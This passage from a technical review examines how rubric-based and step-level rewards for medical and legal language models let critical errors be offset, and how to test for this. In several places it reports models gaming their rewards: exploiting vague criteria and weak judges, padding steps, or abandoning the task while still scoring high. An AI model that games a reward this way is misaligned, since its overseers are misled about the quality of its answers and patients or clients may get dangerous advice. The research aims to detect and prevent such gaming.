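Replacing the vetoes with ordinary averaging lowered the score on InfoBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 82.9 to 80.8, and scores on two other benchmarks also fell. The comparison uses one 7-billion-parameter model and general instructions rather than medical or legal ones, but it isolates the effect of using a veto instead of a deduction fairly well.

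Li and colleagues also warn that a veto makes a badly specified constraint more harmful. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the system's decisions about loopholes when it had reference answers, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. The model trained without reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 it reached with ordinary criteria and no vetoes. A medical developer should have experts review proposed vetoes before training on them.

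### Rejecting a whole group of answers

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, keep the rubric out of the reward entirely. Their reward measures how likely the model's reasoning makes a reference answer, with more weight on the words whose probability depends most on the reasoning. The rubric only decides whether the model may learn from a group of answers to the same question. A group must pass two gates:

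- At least one answer in the group meets each criterion.
- Each of the top 25% of answers by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If the group fails, training skips it and returns to the question in a later round. This prevents the model from learning which of several useless answers is the least bad. Without the gates, a model meant to revise scientific paragraphs sometimes stopped revising them and still received high rewards.

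On medical questions, the gates raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 54.2% to 56.1%. On legal contracts, they made almost no difference (80.8 against 80.6). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format of the answers, which is hard to cover with criteria. Adding the rubric scores to the reward instead of using them as gates gave worse results in medicine and paragraph revision.

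These gates protect the training process more than the patient. With five criteria, a top answer can fail two, including the allergy check, and still pass. The first gate requires only that at least one answer in the group passes that check. A developer would need a separate veto on each answer to keep the amoxicillin prescription from being rewarded.

### Credit that depends on other credit

An answer that recommends amoxicillin to a patient who can't take it should earn no credit for getting the dose right. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term false credit propagation for cases where an answer earns credit for one criterion despite failing another on which that credit depends. The same error occurs in reverse when an answer loses points for omitting a warning that didn't apply.

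Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw up a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. It then adjusts each criterion's score *p* according to its prerequisites:

adjusted score = *p* × [*a*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)λ₁] × [*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₂)λ₂] × …,

where each *a* is the adjusted score of a prerequisite. The factor λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the other one holds.

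Suppose the steps of the pneumonia chains are scored as five equally weighted criteria, and the dose score depends strongly on whether the drug is a safe choice. In the amoxicillin answer, the drug scores only 0.10, which lowers the dose score from 0.95 to 0.27 and the answer's total from 0.78 to 0.64. The plain answer's total falls only from 0.75 to 0.72, so it now ranks higher.

However, GEAR removes only undeserved credit, so the other criteria keep their full credit even when the answer contains a critical error. If two more routine criteria unrelated to the drug are added, the amoxicillin answer wins again, by 0.731 to 0.729.

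Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph as GEAR but removes all credit for a criterion whose prerequisite fails. The table gives scores after training on HealthBench and on PLawBench, the Chinese legal benchmark.

| Rule | HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B | PLawBench, Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | PLawBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
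| Plain sum | 56.7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 69.5 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 66.7 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 75.2 | 62.5 | 76.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the plain sum in all four comparisons, probably because the gates fired when they should not have. When human annotators had found the dependency satisfied, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit for the dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

This is the strongest evidence here against gates, but it counts against having many of them. The HealthBench rubrics contain about 11 dependencies each, and hard gating enforces them all using a small judge model's verdicts. A few vetoes for critical errors would fire far less often. The benchmarks also award points for separate criteria, so they favour a rule that preserves partial credit. Their scores don't show how often each trained model gave dangerous advice.

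The graph can also be wrong. Human reviewers accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 dependencies, but nobody measured how many the graphs missed. Randomly rearranging the dependencies lowered the HealthBench score to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's score.

### False alarms, missed errors and groups with no reward

Each design has a different weakness when its gate is wrong or when no answer passes.

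| Design | Gate fires on a sound answer | Every answer fails the gate |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | The answer loses one group's share of the reward | Other groups can still separate the answers |
| RLR³ | The answer gets 0 | All get 0 if the check is yes-or-no |
| CARE | The answer gets 0 | All get 0 |
| Direct Reasoning Optimization | Training may skip the whole group, including its good answers | Training skips the question until a later round |
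| GEAR | Dependent criteria lose part of their credit | Other criteria can still separate the answers |

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get 0. With eight answers per question, all eight fail 66% of the time if the model passes the gate in 5% of its attempts, but 6% of the time if it passes in 30%. The critical errors that a model makes most often are therefore the hardest to train away with a veto alone. The single-group version of ProRubric had this problem with about two thirds of its groups of answers, which got identical rewards. This may explain its lower coverage.

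Yes-or-no verdicts also lose information when they are used to rank answers. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score groups of answers on several criteria. The total scores put 75.3% of the groups in exactly the right order when the scores were graded, but only 31.4% when each score was reduced to pass or fail, partly because many answers tied. A gate should therefore decide only whether an answer is acceptable, and graded scores should rank the answers that pass.

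Failing answers can also get a small graded reward, as long as this reward depends only on the critical item and stays below the reward for any passing answer. An answer that mentions the allergy but still prescribes amoxicillin could score slightly above one that ignores it. If the small reward depended on the other criteria, the model would learn to write dangerous answers that are better organised. Another option is to train the model on examples of safe answers first, so that some of its attempts pass.

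A gate can also fail to cancel credit when it should. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a judge might pass an answer on "checks the allergy record and avoids penicillins" because the answer mentions the record, even though it prescribes amoxicillin. It would be safer to split a compound criterion into separate yes-or-no questions and require the answer to pass them all.

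*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related problem called vacuous credit, where a generic statement earns the same reward as the required action. For example, "Make sure the patient has no allergies" might earn credit for an allergy check even if no one looked at the record.

Training makes such gaps worse because the model learns to exploit them. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned credits that all the stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A gate's error rate measured on ordinary answers before training is therefore likely to understate its error rate during training.

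Some checks don't need a judge's opinion. In RLR³, a language model extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. In tests with deliberately misleading answers, this method gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the language model was given the correct values. The improvement is modest, but the same precaution would suit a program that checks prescriptions against the allergy list. The language model that extracts the drug shouldn't be given the list.

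### Gating each step or the final choice

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) reports a rare test of gates on reasoning steps. The system scores each step on seven qualities, including whether it follows logically and whether retrieved documents support it. A step gets the weighted average of all seven scores if its logic and fact scores are both at least 0.5. Otherwise it gets the lower of those two scores.

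Suppose the amoxicillin step scores 0.10 for factual support and 0.95 for everything else. The weighted average would be 0.78, but the gate lowers the step's score to 0.10. A failed step gets a graded score instead of zero, so the model can learn from small improvements.

Training with the gate did not make the model more accurate on new questions than ordinary GRPO did. In a follow-up on 100 questions that require facts from several documents, the model trained with the gate answered 19 correctly and the one trained with GRPO answered 18. Removing any one of the seven qualities changed the result by at most one question.

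Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate scores lose their value once a formula adds them up again. That may be right, but the experiment did not test training without offsetting. The reward for a whole chain was

3 × outcome reward + 0.5 × format reward + average step score.

The gate applies within each step. The step scores are then averaged, so good steps can offset a failed one, and the amoxicillin chain would still have a higher average than the plain chain. The outcome reward also counts for three times as much as a perfect average, so a chain with a failed step and a right answer scores higher than a chain with flawless steps and a wrong answer. PURE trains on the worst step, so it is a better test of whether it helps to stop good steps from offsetting bad ones.

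The runs were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. They used one 3-billion-parameter model, 500 training questions per dataset and one random seed, and the follow-up lasted 30 training steps. The main runs sampled only two answers per question, so GRPO penalized a dangerous step no more than a slightly clumsy one.

The same researchers had more success with a rule for choosing the final answer. Several models write candidate answers, and the system returns the most common one by default. It returns a judge model's choice instead only if that choice appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer doesn't. If neither appears there, the system can return a separately derived answer that does.

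The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers fixed the rule before they tested it on the smaller set.

| Way of choosing | 300 questions | 30 further questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge's favourite | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Evidence rule | 17.3 | 26.7 |

On the 30 further questions, the evidence rule replaced the most common answer eight times and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The judge did worst when it could choose freely. The counts are small, as 26.7% and 20.0% represent eight and six correct answers. Some of the gain may also come from the separately derived answers, which the other methods couldn't use. On 500 arithmetic problems, where the system recalculated the answer instead of searching documents, it reached 58.2%, compared with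 56.8% for the judge's top choice.

A word-for-word match would be the wrong condition for a prescription, because pneumonia guidelines name amoxicillin too. A better rule would remove every candidate whose drug conflicts with the patient's record and let the judge choose among the rest. For a legal brief, the system could remove candidates that cite a case missing from an official database.

A gate on the final choice needs no training signal, so it avoids the problem of groups in which every answer gets 0. A false alarm usually removes only one candidate. If no candidate passes, the system should send the question to a doctor or lawyer instead of returning the most common answer, as the evidence rule does.

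## Testing whether a scoring system lets errors be offset

Most published comparisons count only correct final answers, so a developer has to test for offsetting directly, by comparing the scores the system gives to a polished reasoning chain with one critical error and a plainer chain without one.

### Building the pairs

Each faulty chain should contain exactly one critical error and still reach the right final answer. If its answer differed from the correct chain's, the system could pick the correct chain from the answer alone. For the pneumonia patient, the question could ask for the diagnosis, so both chains answer "pneumonia" but only one prescribes amoxicillin. In the negligence case, both could conclude that the defendant was at fault, while only one works out that the limitation period has expired.

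*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows that such errors can go undetected when only the final answer is checked. The study inserts single errors into 193 sound records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, producing 416 faulty records. Judge models that were given only the final answer flagged 56% of the sound records and no greater share of the faulty records with the same answer. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent skipped a laboratory check that should come before an order.

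The sound chain in each pair should be a separate, plainer answer to the same question. *MedPRMBench* pairs each faulty chain with its original, the version without the error, which makes this test too easy. The other steps score about the same in both versions, so the mean would rank the two correctly even if they had 100 steps. The five-step amoxicillin chain, for example, has a mean of 0.78, while its original would have 0.95. The mean ranks the faulty chain higher only when the sound chain is a separate answer like the plain one.

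The failure rate therefore depends on how plain the sound chains in the pairs are. Averaging ranks the amoxicillin chain above any sound chain with a mean below 0.78, so a developer could produce a high or low failure rate just by choosing different sound chains. It is better to use sound chains that the language model actually writes, and to use the same pairs for every scoring system being compared.

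*MedPRMBench* is still a useful source of faulty chains, but a developer would have to select those with a single error, have experts confirm that the error is critical, and find a new chain to pair with each.

### Recording whether the system noticed the error

The developer then records the score of the wrong step and whether it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.5. If the error is an omission, the developer uses the score of the step that the omission makes unsafe, such as a prescription without an allergy check.

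The original version of each faulty chain serves as a control. A reward model that gives every step a low score would appear to detect every error, so the same step should also score high when the error is absent. Ghafouri subtracts the share of originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty versions it flags.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, use a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which a model flags the faulty version and clears the correct one. They tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the models did worse. One small model, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the faulty notes but also 93% of the correct ones, and got fewer than 5% of pairs right. Yet it ranked in the top three by F1 on one of the four test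 sets. A model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the notes are faulty, so F1 alone is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise errors.

The developer should record the score itself and not rely on a written critique. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had approved a faulty record, and in nine of them the judge had done so despite pointing out that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Rewording some sound steps without changing their meaning is also useful. If their scores drop, the reward model is reacting to the wording.

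### Recording which chain wins

The saved step scores are enough to compare all the aggregation rules without rerunning the reward model. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs.

| | Pairs | Faulty chain wins under the mean | Faulty chain wins under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error noticed | 150 | 40 | 2 |
| Error unnoticed | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| **All pairs** | **200** | **70 (35%)** | **32 (16%)** |

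The 40 noticed errors whose chains still win under the mean are cases of risk compensation. Switching to the minimum prevents 38 of them. In the other two, a false alarm presumably gave a step in the sound chain an even lower score than the error.

In 30 pairs with an unnoticed error, the faulty chain wins under either rule, so better step scoring is needed to catch the error. It is also needed for the other 20, where the sound chain wins only because it happens to score higher. The faulty chain might have beaten a sound chain with lower scores.

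Without separating noticed from unnoticed errors, the developer would know only that the failure rate had fallen from 35% to 16%. They might keep trying new formulas, even though a new formula could fix at most two of the remaining 32 failures.

### Lengthening the faulty chain

Next, the developer adds correct steps that don't address the error, such as restating the patient's age or recommending rest, and scores the faulty chain again. None of these steps may mention the allergy, since that could count as starting to correct the error. The chain is just as dangerous as before, so its score shouldn't rise.

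Pairs in which the faulty chain initially loses are the most informative. Under mean scoring, for example, a four-step version of the amoxicillin chain loses to the plain chain, but adding one idle step reverses the ranking. The number of idle steps needed to reverse a ranking is a useful measure of how easily a system lets errors be offset. If 20 steps don't reverse it, padding is probably a minor problem in chains of ordinary length.

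Some of the idle steps should come before the error and some after it. Steps added after the error can't change the error's score if the reward model reads only the chain so far, but steps added before it can, for example by making the chain look more careful.

The sound chain also needs a similar test that adds useful steps, such as checks of kidney function and other drugs, because a system that multiplies step scores could pass the padding test and still penalise careful reasoning.

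### Error types, severity and false alarms

An overall failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness, so the developer should repeat the test for each type of error and each level of severity. In Ghafouri's experiments, the medical model MedGemma 27B did only moderately worse overall than the general model it was built from, but it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges missed none.

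Nine overdoses are too few to estimate a rate, a common problem with the worst errors. Only 12 of the 416 faulty records were in the highest category of harm, and fixed rules assigned the categories without review by clinicians. A system that makes no mistakes on 30 pairs could still have a true failure rate as high as 10%. The developer should therefore spend most of the budget for new pairs on the errors that could do the most harm, even if they are rare in practice.

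The false-alarm rate should come from sound chains of every kind, including long ones and ones that recommend something unusual for a good reason. Including mistakes the language model makes by itself also helps, because planted errors may be easier to spot. Ghafouri looked for the model's own mistakes in 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. A stricter, rule-based checker flagged nine of them, in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

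### Editing answers before training

A developer can also find out which behaviour a reward encourages before training with it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100.

| Edit | Sum of separate criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
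| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase, which serves as the control, changes the reward by about one point although the meaning stays the same, so other changes of that size may be noise. With the summed reward, adding a needless high-risk test therefore brings no penalty, and deleting the key advice brings almost none. Naming a single item raises the reward about eight times as much as that deletion lowers it. A model that learns from this reward has much more incentive to mention many things than to get the main decision right, and training did make its answers less appropriate.

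ProRubric, which gives credit for groups of criteria, penalises the needless test but takes off only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, no more than it awards for naming an item. The edit test would therefore have shown in advance that grouping the criteria only partly solves the problem.

For a step-level reward model, the edits could be adding a step that reads "consider kidney function" without doing so, adding an unjustified procedure, and deleting the allergy check. If the reward protects the patient, the deletion should lower it by more than all the additions together can raise it.

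The test covers only tricks that the developer thinks of, so it helps to add edits based on tricks that models discovered in earlier training runs, such as replying "Thank you", splitting one step into ten, or solving an easier problem in addition to the original.

### Checking again after training

After training, the developer should repeat the pair test on chains written by the trained model, which may have learned errors that the reward model misses. The developer also needs criteria that weren't used in training, preferably written by clinicians or lawyers who haven't seen the reward.

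The judge used for testing should be unrelated to the one used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the sum lowered a model's appropriateness by 8.2 points when measured with a judge from the same family as the training judge, but by 28.1 points when measured with an unrelated judge. The gain on the detailed criteria was also much larger with the related judge, at 17.7 points compared with 5.5.

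Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. When training used a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 training steps of when the scores from stronger judges peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it is calculated using the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric lacks an allergy check.

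### When a critical error turns up in use

A deployed system has four main options when a check finds a critical error.

| Action | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the answer | The language model makes the error only occasionally | A later attempt contains the same error and passes |
| Repair it and check again | One error in a long, otherwise sound chain | Other steps still depend on the old advice |
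| Withhold it | No reviewer is available, and wrong advice is worse than none | A person with an urgent problem gets no help |
| Pass it to a clinician or lawyer | The error keeps returning, or the case needs judgment | The reviewer is too busy or misses the error |

Regenerating the answer uses the fewest resources of the options, but it can let through an error that the language model keeps making. Suppose a check catches 75% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and the system keeps trying until an answer passes. If the model dangerously prescribes amoxicillin in 30% of its attempts, about 10% of the released answers are dangerous. At 90%, about 70% are.

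The system should therefore stop after a few failures. If the attempts are independent, three flags in a row would occur in about 2% of the easier cases and 31% of the harder ones, so they are a good sign that the case should go to a person.

A repaired answer needs a complete new check. If the system withholds an answer, it should still show the user how urgently to seek help, because doing nothing can be dangerous too.

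The number of cases that can go to a person depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common critical errors are. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. If 5% of records did, 63% of the warnings would be real. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day, ten of them with a critical error, and the check catches eight or nine. If 25% of its warnings are real, it would raise about 34 a day.

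*For the record*, a review of AI systems that draft clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. At that pace, 34 warnings a day would take about two and a half hours. A small clinic might not have that time, and reviewers who see three false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss them. Regenerating a flagged draft once before involving a person would remove many of the false alarms.

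### How well professionals catch the error

Passing an answer to a professional helps only if that person spots the mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes several studies of how often this happens. In one, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed false statements about as often as omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions.

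Flawed advice can also make physicians' own reasoning worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

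The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that comes closest to a human version of risk compensation. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, to establish its credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A reviewer who has just read four sound steps about pneumonia may also be inclined to accept the fifth.

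Showing the reviewer more of the model's reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from language models greatly reduced the benefit to physicians, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

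A specific warning seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Because half the recommendations contained errors, the warnings were also justified much more often than they would be in ordinary use.

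These results support showing the reviewer the suspicious step next to the relevant part of the record, such as "amoxicillin" beside "anaphylaxis after penicillin". For a legal claim, the system could show the filing date next to the deadline. The trials all involve clinicians, but the lawyers whose corrected brief contained even more fake citations had also been warned.

Professionals catch some errors that automated checks miss. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, while two automated checkers flagged 43 and 36. The physicians flagged more problems with clinical reasoning and fewer with readability than the checkers did. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that models often overlooked subtle contradictions between a patient's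 findings and treatment, which physicians recognised.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases. Suppose an automated check misses 25 of 100 critical errors, and a reviewer who reads every answer catches a third of all errors. About 17 errors remain if their mistakes are independent, but all 25 remain if the reviewer catches only errors that the check also catches.

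Ghafouri found that combining six judge models helped little because they missed mostly the same errors. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors. Adding the rule-based checker raised this to 97%, but the checker's false-alarm rate is unknown because Ghafouri used only sound records that had already passed it.

A developer can measure the overlap by mixing some of the faulty chains from the pair test into the reviewers' normal workload, with safeguards so that none reaches a patient or client. If the reviewers miss the same errors as the reward model, a fixed check, such as comparing each drug with the allergy list, will probably help more than another reviewer.
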